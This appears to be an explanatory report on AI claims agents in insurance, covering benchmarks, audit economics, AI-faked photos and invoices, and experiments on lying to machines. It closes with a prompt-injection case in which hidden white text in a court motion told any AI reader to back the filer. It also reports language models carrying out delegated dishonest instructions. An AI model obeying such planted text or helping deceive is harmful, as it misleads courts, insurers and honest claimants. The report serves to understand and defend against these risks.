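### Easier than real claims, with weaker models

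InsClaimBench probably overstates how well these six models would do on an insurer's real files. It contains only text, so no model had to interpret photographs. Its files include all the evidence needed to apply each rule, while real files have missing pages and documents that contradict each other. Nobody in the benchmark fabricates evidence or otherwise tries to deceive the insurer.

The six models were not the strongest available by December 2026. Three have "Flash" in their names, which companies usually use for faster, cheaper versions. Better models would probably score higher, though nobody has published their results on this benchmark. Insurers may still choose the cheaper ones, given how little Lemonade spends on handling a pet claim.

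Some evidence suggests that following complicated policy wording is no longer the main obstacle to deciding claims accurately. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested models on an invented construction insurance policy with exceptions inside exceptions. The policy never pays to fix a defective part, but it pays for damage the defect causes to other property. It pays for damage done to reach the defect only if the project is worth at least £100 million, or at least £500 million for a design defect. In April 2026, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 both got all 74 scenarios right. On 20 harder scenarios, four set-ups using these models and one other each got between 18 and 20 right.

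Simpson and colleagues work for a company that promotes its own rule engine, so they had no incentive to find that language models did well. A non-lawyer wrote the scenarios and the expected answers, and no construction insurance specialist checked them. More importantly, the models received the facts as labelled fields, such as the project's value and the type of defect. In InsClaimBench, a model must find the facts in a claim file, and the weak scores on causation suggest that much of the difficulty is in finding them.

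They also found that GPT-5.4 failed 2 of 58 construction scenarios in March but none a month later, under the same name and with the same prompt. An accuracy figure can therefore go out of date even if the insurer changes nothing. In another test, they tried to correct Claude Opus 4.6, which had wrongly refused 7 of 68 applicants under an invented law on spacecraft crews. When they told it to consider each exemption separately, it wrongly refused 4 and wrongly approved 20. An insurer that reworded its instructions to reduce wrongful denials could likewise increase wrongful payments, and would find out only if it counted both.

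### From answering questions to handling a claim

A claims agent also has to look up information, keep track of it and complete the task. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a simulated system for approving insurance claims. The right payment was the claimed amount minus the deductible, up to the policy limit. After the agent had opened the policy page and begun filling in the form, the software changed the limit without announcing it.

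Claude Opus 5 went back to check the current policy and got all 10 claims right. Claude Sonnet 5 got 1 of 10 right, and 9 of 10 when the system showed it the current policy again at the approval step. This is weak evidence because there were so few claims, and Sonnet's improvement is no longer statistically significant after correcting for all the tests in the study, but the fix is easy to add. An agent that checks carefully in one piece of software may not do so in another. When Opus 5 booked clinic appointments whose location changed midway, it succeeded 0 times out of 16 without help, 2 times with a reminder to check, and 15 times when the screen showed the new location.

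Longer tasks have produced much worse results. *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) simulates American healthcare software in which an agent reviews requests for treatment on the insurer's behalf. The agent takes in the request, checks the plan's policy, passes the case through the roles of nurse and physician reviewer, and issues a decision. It has a handbook of 1,290 documents to consult. The best set-up, using Claude Opus 4.6, completed 41.3 percent of attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed 32.0 percent. These numbers are not comparable with the 80 percent on InsClaimBench, because an attempt failed if any required step or document was wrong, even if the decision was right. There is also no full set of human scores for comparison.

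When GPT-5.5 tried each of 25 cases three times, it succeeded at least once on 12 of them but all three times on only 3. Claude Opus 4.6 was much more consistent, getting 10 cases right every time. Inconsistency is worrying for an insurer because two patients with identical requests could get different answers from the less consistent agent, and a single test run would not reveal the problem.

Chen and colleagues also gave agents all 25 cases in one session, as an insurer might with a morning's claims. GPT-5.5's score fell from 32.0 percent to 2.7 percent, and Claude Opus 4.7's from 17.3 percent to 1.3 percent. The agents opened many cases at once, saved partial work and left most cases undecided. An insurer can avoid much of this problem by starting a new session for each claim.

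## How often to check claims when some claimants lie

Nobody lies in InsClaimBench, so a model that applies every rule correctly will pay the right amount. A real claims agent could apply every rule correctly and still pay for a pipe that never burst. The insurer would have to audit the claim to find out, but audits cost money and usually show that the claimant was honest. Since the 1970s, economists have studied how many claims an insurer should audit, which ones it should choose, and why claimants might not believe its promise to audit.

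### Why an insurer should not check everything

The standard starting point is Townsend (1979), *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*. Two people share a risk, but only one of them sees the outcome. The other must pay for a check to learn it, and the check is always accurate. Townsend first looked for the best contract when each report either always or never leads to a check. In insurance, that contract is a policy with a deductible. The policyholder bears small losses because they are not worth checking, and the insurer checks every claim for a larger loss.

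Townsend then showed that checking every claim wastes money. Anyone who invents a loss is certain to fail, so lying is much worse than honesty. Lying would still be worse if the insurer checked slightly less often, and with harsh enough penalties, the insurer could check very rarely. This requires a way to pick claims at random with agreed odds, and Townsend assumed a "machine (urn)" that both sides know to work as described.

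### A small model of lying and checking

Suppose some people who have had no loss are considering filing a false claim worth *L*. If the insurer pays, they gain *L*. If an audit exposes them, they get nothing and pay a penalty *P*, such as a fine or legal costs, which does not go to the insurer. The insurer audits a share *a* of claims at a cost of *c* each, and an audit exposes a false claim with probability *d*.

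The chance of exposure is then *ad*, and the average gain from lying is

(1 − *ad*)*L* − *adP*.

Claimants are indifferent between lying and not claiming when this equals zero, which happens at

*a* = *L* / (*d*(*L* + *P*)).

The insurer's choice depends on the share of claims that are false, *s*. An audit costs *c* and saves *sdL* on average, so the insurer is indifferent between auditing and paying when

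*s* = *c* / (*dL*).

Bourgeon and Picard (2012), in *Fraudulent Claims and Nitpicky Insurers*, derive more general forms of both conditions, for policyholders who dislike risk.

Suppose a false claim is worth $500, the penalty for lying is $2,000, an audit costs $20, and an audit exposes four in five false claims. The insurer then audits 25 percent of claims, and 5 percent of claims are false. If the insurer audited fewer, lying would pay and more people would lie. Once more than 5 percent of claims were false, the average audit would save more than it cost, so the insurer would audit more. If it audited more than 25 percent, lying would lose money on average and fewer people would lie. Audits would then save less than they cost, so the insurer would cut back.

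The penalty has no effect on the share of claims that are false. Raising it to $4,500 leaves that share at 5 percent because the insurer halves its audit rate to 12.5 percent. Cheaper audits reduce the share of false claims but don't change the audit rate.

### Better fakes and cheaper checks

AI could lower both *d* and *c*. Convincing fake photographs and invoices would make audits less likely to expose a lie, while software could make each audit cheaper. The table shows what happens if fakes halve *d*, if software cuts *c* to $5, and if both happen. The last column gives the combined cost of audits and paid false claims, averaged over all claims.

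| Case | Audit cost | Chance of exposing a lie | Audit rate | False share of claims | Insurer's cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $20 | 0.8 | 25% | 5% | $25.00 |
| Better fakes | $20 | 0.4 | 50% | 10% | $50.00 |
| Cheaper checks | $5 | 0.8 | 25% | 1.25% | $6.25 |
| Both | $5 | 0.4 | 50% | 2.5% | $12.50 |

In this example, cheap checks more than offset better fakes, but only because the $5 check exposes lies as reliably as the $20 one. If it exposed only one lie in five, 5 percent of claims would again be false, and the insurer would have to check every claim to keep the share at 5 percent.

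One in five is also the lowest value of *d* at which audits can deter anyone. Below it, lying pays even if the insurer checks every claim. At *d* = 0.15, for instance, a liar still gains $125 on average. The insurer could press for a harsher penalty, but an honest person wrongly accused of lying might suffer it too.

Claimants can also make audits more expensive. Bond and Crocker's *Hardball and the soft touch* considers policyholders who spend money to make their losses harder to verify, hoping for a larger settlement. A claimant with a language model could do this cheaply by sending the insurer 300 pages of plausible records. If that raised the cost of an audit from $20 to $40, the false share would also double.

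### Paying less when checks do not work

An insurer that can't expose exaggeration can still make it less profitable by changing how much it pays for each extra dollar claimed. In *Is Honesty the Best Policy?*, Crocker and Morgan (1998) study this approach when claimants can exaggerate a loss at some cost to themselves. Suppose false evidence for one more dollar of loss costs the claimant 30 cents. If the insurer pays 90 cents for each extra dollar claimed, the claimant makes 60 cents by exaggerating. The insurer could remove this profit by paying only 30 cents, but then an honest claimant with a large loss would bear 70 cents of every further dollar. Crocker and Morgan's contracts allow some exaggeration because eliminating it would leave policyholders with too little coverage.

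*Insurance Fraud and Optimal Claims Settlement Strategies* (Crocker and Tennyson, 2002) applies the idea to liability insurance, where an insurer pays people its customer has injured. Crocker and Tennyson find that the insurer should systematically underpay as claims get larger, until the expected cost of lawsuits outweighs the saving. They also tested the theory on motor injury claims. According to the University of Michigan's *Study Shows Insurers Underpay Claims To Discourage Fraud*, about three-quarters of these claims involved a sprain, which a doctor may be unable to verify, and about a third included lost wages.

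This policy underpays honest people with sprains, because their injuries resemble ones that other people fake. If AI makes false evidence easier to produce for many more kinds of loss, insurers will have a reason to underpay those too. An agent that offers somewhat less than the claimed amount on every hard-to-verify loss would be following this theory.

### Honest claimants who fail an audit

The model so far assumes that an audit never rejects an honest claim. Suppose instead that it does so with probability *f*. The share of honest claims rejected is then *af*. With the starting numbers and an *f* of 2 percent, that is 0.5 percent, or 50 in every 10,000. If better fakes raise the audit rate to 50 percent, the number doubles to 100, even though audits are just as accurate on honest claims as before.

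False alarms also change the insurer's incentives, because a wrongly rejected claim saves it $500 unless the claimant fights back. Its condition for breaking even on an audit becomes

*sdL* + (1 − *s*)*fL* = *c*.

If an audit costs $20 and *f* is 2 percent, the insurer breaks even when 2.6 percent of claims are false. If *f* is 4 percent, audits cover their cost even when no claims are false. If an audit costs $5, an *f* of 1 percent is enough for that.

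Cheap checks can therefore be bad for honest claimants. An insurer with a $5 check and an *f* of 2 percent saves an average of $10 in payouts for every honest claim it checks, so it profits from checking them all. It would then wrongly reject 2 percent of honest claimants, four times the share in the starting case. Successful appeals, fines and bad-faith damages would reduce the profit. The insurer could reject fewer honest claimants by having a competent person review failed audits, but the review would cost money and reduce its profit from auditing.

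### Why claimants may not believe the threat

The insurer would be better off if it could commit in advance to a slightly higher audit rate. At 26 percent, a policyholder who files a false claim loses $20 on average, so nobody in the model would file one. Without that commitment, policyholders file 500 false claims alongside 9,500 honest ones, and audits and wrongful payments together cost the insurer $250,000. With it, the insurer spends about $49,000 auditing the honest claims and pays no false ones.

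Once everyone is honest, these audits find nothing, and the insurer can save the $49,000 by quietly stopping them. Claimants who expect it to stop will lie, and the false share goes back to 5 percent. Economists call this a commitment problem because the insurer would gain over time from keeping its promise to audit, but at each moment would rather break it.

*Auditing claims in the insurance market with fraud* (Picard, 1996) studies a market where insurers cannot tell honest customers from opportunists. If insurers cannot commit to an audit policy, honest policyholders are worse off, and the loss can be large enough to shut the market down. Picard proposes a common agency that bears the cost of audits for all insurers. If the agency paid $15 of each $20 audit, auditing would be worthwhile for insurers at a much lower level of fraud, and the share of claims that are false would fall from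 5 to 1.25 percent. Insurers would still have to fund the agency, but their contributions should not rise with each audit they request.

Bourgeon and Picard propose a less comfortable solution, which is to let insurers nitpick. People often complain that insurers use small print to cut payments to policyholders whose honesty nobody doubts. Like false alarms, these cuts make audits profitable even when the claim is honest, so the threat to audit is more believable. In the example above, cutting payments on audited honest claims by an average of 4 percent would be enough to eliminate false claims. Bourgeon and Picard show that policyholders may prefer some nitpicking when they buy insurance, because less fraud means lower premiums.

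That argument depends on competition passing the savings on to customers and on the insurer being unable to commit. Bourgeon and Picard find that an insurer that can commit should never nitpick, and ideally would pay honest claimants a bonus when it audits them. A reliable way to bind the insurer would therefore remove their justification for the cuts.

### Choosing claims by fraud score

Random audits treat all claims alike, though insurers usually have some idea which ones look wrong. In *Optimal Auditing with Scoring*, Dionne, Giuliano and Picard (2009) worked out how insurers can use that knowledge, drawing on car theft and collision claims from a large European insurer. The average claim cost €1,284 and an estimated 8 percent of claims were false, so a random audit would save about €103 on average, less than the €280 it cost.

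Dionne and colleagues identified 13 warning signs, including falsified or duplicated bills, reluctance to provide originals, pressure for a quick settlement and an unclear description of the accident. Each sign is either present or absent, so there are 2¹³ = 8,192 possible patterns. They ranked the patterns by how much more common each is among false claims than among honest ones. The insurer should audit every claim whose pattern ranks above a certain point and pay the rest.

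The cheapest cut-off was a pattern about three times as common in false claims as in honest ones. A claim with that pattern has a 22 percent chance of being false. Auditing it therefore saves an average of 22 percent of €1,284, or about €280, which just covers the cost of the audit.

For 500,000 claims, this cut-off leads to about 46,000 audits, covering about 26,700 of the 40,000 false claims and 19,500 of the 460,000 honest ones. The insurer saves €21 million, or 41 percent of what fraud was costing it. Dionne and colleagues assume that an investigation always establishes the truth, so honest claimants who are audited face only a delay. If investigators wrongly rejected 2 percent of these claimants, about 390 people would lose valid claims.

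The main calculation leaves out deterrence, so the saving comes from catching false claims. If audits also discourage people from lying, the insurer should lower the cut-off and audit some claims on which it expects to lose money. A manager judging each of those audits on its own would want to cancel them. Dionne and colleagues conclude that an investigation unit should not be a profit centre. They also warn against paying investigators the same bonus for every fraud they catch, because investigators would then neglect groups in which fraud is rarer.

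A claims agent instructed to audit only when the expected saving exceeds the cost will behave like an insurer that cannot commit to audits in advance. It will stop checking the kinds of claim where past audits found little, even if those audits found little because they deterred false claims.

Scoring also raises a fairness problem between groups. In the European data, about 10 percent of claims from motorists without damage cover were false, compared with about 6 percent from those who had it, excluding people whose cars seemed too expensive for their income. The cheapest checking strategy is to check people without damage cover more strictly, including the roughly nine in ten who are honest.

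### What happens when claimants learn the warning signs

A fixed cut-off can still work like a random draw. The insurer knows which claims it will audit, but a claimant who cannot see or control the warning signs knows only that there is some chance of an audit. Dionne and colleagues show that the method also works under some manipulation. If a sign appears in 30 percent of false claims and 5 percent of honest ones, it remains useful until more than five-sixths of liars can suppress it, although it catches fewer liars as more of them do so.

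Some signs of fraud are much easier to hide than others. A language model can turn a muddled description of an accident into a clear one in seconds, but it can't change the policy's start date. If nearly all dishonest claimants use such a tool, most unclear descriptions will come from honest people who write badly, and an insurer that keeps using the old score will audit them instead of the dishonest claimants.

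Claimants can also probe a claims agent by submitting small claims that differ in one detail and seeing which ones lead to questions. If the agent applies a fixed rule, this gradually reveals the cut-off. Random audits are much less vulnerable, because probing them reveals that the insurer checks about 26 percent of claims, which the insurer wants people to know. Combining a score with some random checks therefore makes sense, since claimants can't avoid the random checks by changing their wording.

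### Can software keep the promise?

An insurer could easily build Townsend's urn today by having a random number generator send 26 percent of claims to audit, whatever the claims agent thinks of them. The selection should happen outside the language model, because a model that reads the claim first might respond to how it is written. The generator would keep selecting claims even if managers lose patience with audits that find nothing.

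But the insurer controls the program and can lower the checking rate from 26 percent to 10 percent in a minute, without claimants seeing the change. The code alone does not commit the insurer to the higher rate, so the insurer still needs a reason to keep it.

Reputation may give the insurer a reason to keep its promise to audit. In the example, an insurer that stops auditing saves about $49,000 per 9,500 honest claims until people notice. After that, it again pays $250,000, about $201,000 more than if it had kept its promise. Ignoring interest, it comes out ahead only if claimants take more than four times as long to notice as they later take to trust it again. But claimants have no good way to observe an audit rate, which weakens this protection. An outside auditor could help by inspecting the settings and logs and publishing the number of audits. The insurer could also hire an independent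 firm to carry out a fixed number of checks, so that it would save nothing by skipping them.

Even if an insurer were bound to an audit rate, it could still treat people unfairly after an audit. In *Commitment and Nitpicky Behaviors in Insurance*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) find that when an insurer can commit to how often it audits but not to how hard it nitpicks, fraud disappears but nitpicking doesn't. They recommend automating claims so that the insurer pays the agreed sum without discretion, for instance through smart contracts, which are programs that pay when set conditions hold. Automation suits flight delay claims better than burst pipe claims, where somebody has to judge the cause.

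Chen, Li and colleagues also argue that an insurer's promise not to nitpick is credible for small claims, because arguing over them costs more than it saves. They cite insurers that use AI to settle small claims within 30 seconds. But the same technology could undermine the promise. If an agent can search the policy for a reason to cut a $300 claim at almost no cost, the expense of staff time no longer deters the insurer from disputing it.

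Their evidence that nitpicking often affects honest people comes from complaints. Americans made 136,232 complaints about property and casualty insurers between 2005 and 2011, nearly three-quarters of them about claim settlements, and almost 60 percent of these succeeded. Like an overturn rate, this success rate covers only contested decisions.

### How real claimants differ from the model

The model's claimants lie whenever they would gain from it. Lammers and Schiller (2010) point out that both main theories of insurance fraud, one based on costly checks and the other on costly exaggeration, treat people as selfish and amoral. Some evidence supports this assumption. They cite a study of Canadian car insurance by Georges Dionne and Robert Gagné, which found that cover replacing a stolen car at full cost for two years increased theft claims. The cover had no significant effect on thefts of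 parts such as wheels and radios, which suggests that the increase came from fraud rather than carelessness.

The European car data fit the simple model less well. With an audit cost of €280, an average claim of €1,284 and audits that never fail, the formula predicts that 22 percent of claims will be false, but the estimated share was 8 percent. The comparison is rough because the insurer used warning signs to choose which claims to audit. Still, 8 percent is too low to make random audits worthwhile, so if everyone were an opportunist, more people should have been lying. Dionne and colleagues account for this by assuming that each person has a private moral aversion to fraud. More audits then reduce fraud gradually, and some people may go on lying even if the insurer can commit to an audit policy.

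Morals also seem to vary with circumstances. Zanghieri found that social norms, the price of cover and labour market conditions all affected fraud against compulsory insurance. Bourgeon and Picard cite surveys in which people who thought their premiums too high were more willing to accept fraud. An insurer that uses an agent to underpay honest claimants may therefore create some of the dishonesty it is trying to prevent.

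Sharon Tennyson's review, *Moral, social, and economic dimensions of insurance claims fraud*, reports that most research finds opportunistic fraud, such as padding a real claim, to be more common than planned criminal fraud. One explanation follows from the model. Suppose people pad real claims by $100 and the insurer refuses only the extra amount. A $20 audit that detects four padded claims in five then breaks even only when 25 percent of claims are padded. The insurer can discourage padding by refusing the whole claim when it finds any, but an honest claimant who is wrongly accused then loses far more.

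People also don't know the true audit rate. Dionne and colleagues model someone who hears how a few other people's false claims turned out and adjusts their beliefs about the rate. More audits still reduce fraud in this version, but luck affects who lies. If the insurer audits 25 percent of claims and someone has heard of four false ones, there is a 32 percent chance that the insurer audited none of them, and that person may well conclude that nobody checks.

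The simple model also treats each claim as a single encounter, although most policyholders renew. An insurer could therefore raise a policyholder's premiums after a claim instead of auditing the claim. This discourages false claims without requiring proof, but honest claimants also pay more.

The formulas give the levels at which lying and checking settle, but not how long that takes. Dionne and colleagues leave open how people learn to hide fraud and how insurers respond. If a new kind of fake suddenly halved the chance of exposure, a false $500 claim would bring in $250 on average until the insurer noticed and doubled its audits.

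## False photographs and documents made with AI

People now need little skill to make fake evidence that lowers an insurer's chance of detecting a lie. A phone editing app can add a dent to a photo of a bumper in minutes, and a language model can write the repair invoice. Insurers report seeing more fake photos and invoices, but it is hard to say how many more because published fraud totals don't separate AI-made evidence from other fraud.

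### What claimants send in

Many fakes are real photographs with something added. The British insurer Admiral has caught a picture of a designer watch with damage added by an AI filter, and pictures of shoes and a car with damage added in Photoshop. In another case, the same damaged car appeared in two claims with different number plates. Admiral calls many of the manipulated images amateurish, though it can only judge the ones it detected.

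An edited photograph of a car is hard to catch because most of it is real. The car exists, belongs to the claimant, and has the number plate listed on the policy. A fraudster who generates the whole picture has to get all those details right. Even so, Aviva (2026), another British insurer, reports a growing number of claims with AI-generated images or manipulated documents, particularly in motor insurance, where fraudsters use AI to fabricate accident scenes.

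Documents matter most where an insurer can't easily inspect the loss. A travel insurer, for example, may have only a foreign hospital's bill as evidence. Insurance Business' *London's IFED targets travel insurance fraudsters in nationwide operation* describes a defendant who pleaded guilty to fraud over a travel claim supported by fabricated papers for medical treatment in the Caribbean. Forgers could make such papers long before AI, but a language model makes them easier to produce and gets the medical vocabulary right.

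### How a van driver's claim came apart

Auto Express reports that a van driver claimed from the insurer LV= for damage to the front bumper. The driver sent a photograph of the damage and a repair invoice for more than £1,000. LV='s anti-fraud team found the original photograph, which showed no damage, on the driver's social media profile.

The team could compare the two pictures side by side, so it didn't need to prove anything about the pixels. But it was lucky that the driver had edited a picture already posted online. If the driver had edited a new photograph of the van, there would have been no public original to find.

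Facts from outside the file also exposed a much larger fraud, described in Insurance Business' *'It was deepfakes setting me up' claims insurance scammer*. A man supported a claim for a damaged Range Rover with photographs, altered bank statements and a forged Los Angeles police report. The insurer paid £59,987 before it emerged that he had not left the UK. He blamed deepfakes but pleaded guilty in March 2025, and the court ordered him to repay the money.

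The City of London Police investigated a man who had reported a Lego collection stolen. Officers found matching sets on display in his living room and copies of fake invoices on his computer. He had made another claim under a different name, but the bank details led back to him, and the passport and driving licence authorities confirmed that the identity papers were fraudulent.

These cases may make outside evidence look more important than it usually is. When an insurer refuses a claim because a picture looks edited, the claimant often gives up, and nobody writes about the case.

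### What the fraud counts include

The Association of British Insurers (ABI), the industry's trade body, put detected fraud at £1.34 billion in 2025 (Hughes, 2026, *Insurance fraud hits £1.34bn as criminals target bigger payouts*). The value rose by 14 percent while the number of claims fell by 2.7 percent. In November, Zurich's British business reported a record £109.3 million of fraudulent claims (Simms, 2026, *Zurich detects record £109.3m of fraudulent claims*).

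| Who counted | Period | Claims | Value | Average claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British insurers together (ABI) | 2025 | 93,900 | £1.34 billion | £14,300 |
| Aviva, including Direct Line | 2025 | 18,400 | £233 million | about £12,700 |
| Zurich UK | Year to September 2026 | 4,359 | £109.3 million | about £25,100 |

Small changes in these totals don't mean much. The ABI first announced 98,400 fraudulent claims for 2024, but Insurance News' *UK industry on offensive as fraud costs climb* gave 96,500, the 2024 total that a 2.7 percent fall implies. Aviva's total is a record partly because it includes, for the first time, claims from Direct Line, which Aviva bought in July 2025.

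None of the totals separates out AI-made evidence, yet some reports attribute all of the fraud to AI. An automated summary in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *AI-Generated Evidence Fuels Record Insurance Fraud at Aviva* (2026), attributes Aviva's entire total to AI tools, but Aviva itself gives a larger role to ordinary exaggeration of repair costs, injuries and lost earnings. Honest John's *AI-doctored images behind 71% surge in fraudulent insurance claims* (2026) attributes a rise at Admiral to AI in its headline, although Admiral also cites better detection.

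If AI had caused a surge in small padded claims and insurers were catching them, the ABI's count should have risen in 2025. Either the surge is smaller than the headlines suggest or insurers are missing most of these claims. *AI is making fake claims easy. Australia's insurers are fighting back together* (Insurance Business, 2026) reports that Australian insurers say their defences have not kept pace, which fits the second explanation.

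"Detected" fraud also includes less certain cases than the word suggests. Aviva calls its 18,400 claims "suspect", and courts examine very few of them. The total includes any honest claimants whom insurers wrongly accuse. The reported value of fraud may also be too high, because Aviva rejects an entire home claim when it finds that the customer exaggerated part of it. A £10,000 loss exaggerated by £500 could therefore count as £10,500 of fraud. Exaggerated losses were the most common type of fraud in the ABI's figures for 2024, at £466 million, or 40 percent of the total.

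Estimates of all fraud, including undetected fraud, are even less precise, and some of the highest come from companies that sell fraud detection. Hall wrote *The new face of insurance fraud* for SAS, which sells fraud detection software. He repeats figures from the payments company Adyen that the average fake claim costs £84,000 and that one claim in seven is proven fraudulent. The £84,000 figure is almost six times the ABI's average.

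Insurers also have reasons to publicise high fraud figures. Fraud helps explain rising premiums and justifies stricter checks, and a large detected total may deter people from padding claims. A high estimate of *undetected* fraud is less useful to insurers because it suggests to policyholders that false claims often succeed.

### Why detectors miss small edits

*The impact of AI-generated claims and auto insurance fraud*, from the consultancy Milliman, reports that even experienced professionals were right only about half the time about AI-manipulated pictures of damage, no better than guessing. It also reports mixed results from off-the-shelf software. Checks on metadata (the date, device and other details stored with a picture) are easy to get around, and advanced forensic tools often struggle.

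Software that detects AI-made images can be very accurate on images from the generator it was built for. OpenAI reported in 2024 that its detector caught about 98 percent of images made with its own DALL·E 3 and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5 percent of real ones. It caught only 5 to 10 percent of images from other companies' generators. A dishonest claimant chooses the generator, so an insurer using such a detector may get results closer to the lower figure. Newer detectors are trained on images from many generators, but new generators keep appearing.

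Small AI edits are also hard to detect when the rest of the photograph is unchanged. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) examines this problem with 30,000 sets of three pictures: a real photograph, a version in which AI has repainted one area, and a version that keeps the repainted area but restores the original pixels everywhere else. Repainting usually leaves faint traces across the whole picture. Detectors depend heavily on those traces, so they have trouble with the third version, even though it contains the same false content as the second. About half the edits cover less than 5 percent of the picture, as a dent in a bumper might. The edits come from older generators, such as Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the test probably doesn't overstate the problem with current ones.

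A detector that relies on traces of AI editing could flag an honest claimant and pass a dishonest one. Using an AI tool to brighten a dark photograph of a real burst pipe may leave traces across the whole picture, while pasting a false crack into an otherwise untouched photograph leaves very few.

A genuine repair invoice from a garage is often created digitally rather than photographed, so a forged one may contain no trace of editing. An agent can check the arithmetic and the tax number, but the best evidence is usually the garage's own record of the job.

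### What to do with 670 flagged photographs

Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims with one photograph each, and 2 percent of the photographs are fake. Its detector catches 90 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of real pictures. It then flags 180 of the 200 fakes and 490 of the 9,800 real photographs, for a total of 670. The share of flagged photographs that are fake is

180 / (180 + 490) ≈ 27 percent.

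Nearly three in four flagged photographs therefore come from honest claimants. The detector is still useful, because a flagged photograph is over 13 times as likely to be fake as one picked at random, and only 20 of the 9,330 photographs it passes are fake. With the earlier figures of a $500 claim and a $20 audit that exposes four in five lies, an audit pays for itself when more than 5 percent of claims are false. The share among flagged claims is far higher, so a flag justifies an audit, but it is a poor reason to refuse a claim.

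Auditing all 670 claims would cost $13,400 and expose 144 false ones, saving $72,000. Refusing all 670 without an audit would save $335,000 if no policyholder contested the decision, but $245,000 of that would be money owed on valid claims. The insurer could also report all 670 as detected frauds, which would make its fraud team look successful. An agent whose instructions reward it for fraud savings would have the same incentive to refuse every claim, and the savings figure would not show that valid claims had been refused.

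Insurance claims usually contain several photographs. If a detector wrongly flags 5 percent of real photographs and its errors are independent, an honest claimant who sends five has a 23 percent chance of at least one flag. The same phone took all five, so the errors are probably correlated and the true figure would be lower. Still, an insurer that asks for more photographs and treats any flag as suspicious will accuse more honest people.

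A second check helps most when it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose the insurer compares the 670 flagged claims with repair records, and this check is as accurate as the detector but its errors are independent. About 162 fakes and 25 honest claims would fail both checks, so 87 percent of those claims would be false. A second pixel detector would help much less, since both detectors might wrongly flag the same brightened photograph.

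### Checking something other than the pixels

An insurer can require claimants to take photographs in its app, which blocks uploads from the phone's gallery and records the time and place. This stops claimants from submitting an edited copy of an existing photograph. It doesn't stop them from damaging an item on purpose or photographing a fake image on a good screen. The main difficulty for honest claimants is timing. A homeowner with water coming through the ceiling takes pictures with whatever is at hand and then cleans up, so the best evidence may already be in the gallery. People without a recent phone need another way to claim, and some claimants will not want to share their location.

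Signed provenance data works with pictures taken outside the app. A camera that supports it computes a short digital fingerprint of the image and signs it with a secret key stored in the device. If anyone later changes the picture, the fingerprint no longer matches. Editing software can add a signed entry recording what it changed, so an insurer could see that a claimant had only cropped the picture. The signature shows where the file came from but doesn't prove that the scene was real, because a photograph of a screen would also carry a valid signature. Many devices don't sign pictures at all, and messaging apps often strip the data out. An insurer that treats a missing signature as a warning sign would penalise people for owning an older phone.

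Checking outside records burdens claimants the least, and they may not know the insurer has done it. Weather data can confirm a storm, a garage can confirm a repair, and travel records would have exposed the Range Rover claim. Dashcam footage also helped Admiral reject an injury claim by showing that nobody was in the car. However, records can be wrong. Hail may hit one street and miss the weather station, so that an honest claimant has to dispute the weather data. And as with Allianz's food claims, proof that the event happened is often little help in working out how much the claimant lost.

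Inspection gives the best evidence of the amount, but the claimant has to wait and may have to take time off work. *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, also suggests easier steps, including photographs from several angles with an object for scale, original files, and live video in which an adjuster tells the claimant where to point the camera. The firm warns insurers not to overcorrect and delay or wrongly deny valid claims. Ten minutes on a video call would be a modest burden for the 490 honest people in the example, and much better than a refusal.

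Genuine evidence can also become worthless if insurers suspect it is fake. *Woodgate & Clark's Durkin worries as genuine claim footage is being chalked off as AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports this concern from the director of investigation at a British claims firm. An insurer that rejects real footage because it could be fake needs to offer the claimant another way to prove the loss.

### Do people lie more to machines?

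Better fakes matter more if people are also more willing to use them. Verisk's *AI Editing Tools Are Fueling a New Era of Insurance Fraud* (2026) found that 36 percent of consumers would consider digitally altering a claim image or document, even if it broke the insurer's rules. It reported a share of 55 percent among Generation Z, the youngest adults. Verisk sells fraud detection to insurers, and people who say in a survey that they would consider something may never do it. Some respondents may also have taken "altering" to mean making a dark picture brighter.

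Experiments with real money give better evidence, although they involve simpler lies. In *Honesty in the Digital Age* (2022), Cohn, Gesche and Maréchal had people toss a coin in private and report the results, and paid them more for favourable ones. Nobody could tell whether a particular person had lied, but about half of honest reports would be favourable, so the excess measures cheating by the group. Across two experiments with 866 participants, people cheated about three times as much when reporting to a machine as when reporting to a person. Giving the machine human features made no difference.

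People who reported to a person were especially reluctant to claim unlikely runs of luck, apparently because they cared about the impression they made. A live video call may therefore discourage some exaggeration even if the adjuster learns nothing from the picture. In the second experiment, dishonest participants preferred to deal with the machine when they had the choice. An insurer that offers both an AI agent and a telephone line staffed by people might therefore get more of its false claims through the AI agent. The insurer would be wrong to treat that choice as a sign of fraud, though, since most people probably pick the AI agent because it is quicker.

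Claimants can also delegate false reporting to a machine. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, Nature, 2025) describes experiments that paid people according to the die rolls they reported. About 95 percent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, and about 75 percent were honest when they had to give a machine explicit rules for reporting. Fewer than 16 percent were honest when they could set the machine a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, which let them profit from a lie without explicitly asking for one.

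Köbis and colleagues had people write instructions in ordinary language for language models and for human agents. The models carried out most of the fully dishonest instructions, while the human agents usually refused. Explicitly prohibiting the particular lie made the models less likely to follow such instructions but usually didn't stop them entirely. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may refuse more often.

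Neither set of experiments involved an insurance claim, and the participants did not risk prosecution or a cancelled policy. The results on delegation are still relevant to the personal agents that Lemonade plans to support. A customer who tells an agent to get as much as possible for a ruined kitchen has set a goal much like the one in the experiment and may never ask how the agent arrived at $18,000. The insurer would then find it harder to tell padding from a mistake, because the customer could truthfully say they had not written the list.

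## Text written to sway the agent

In July 2026, Matthew Elliott, who was suing the New York Bariatric Group without a lawyer, asked a Connecticut court to rule for him by default, arguing that the other side had failed to do what the rules required. The clerk had already refused once. Elliott's new motion contained tiny white text on the white page, under the heading and at the end, instructing any AI model reading the motion to agree with it and to help undo the clerk's refusal.

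Judge Walter Spader found the text because he was reading on paper and noticed odd gaps. According to Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026), he ordered Elliott on July 31 to explain himself and warned him about concealed text. Elliott then hid more messages in later filings, one of them on the morning of the hearing. He said the later messages were jokes and that he had been auditing whether the court used AI, but Spader did not believe the audit explanation.

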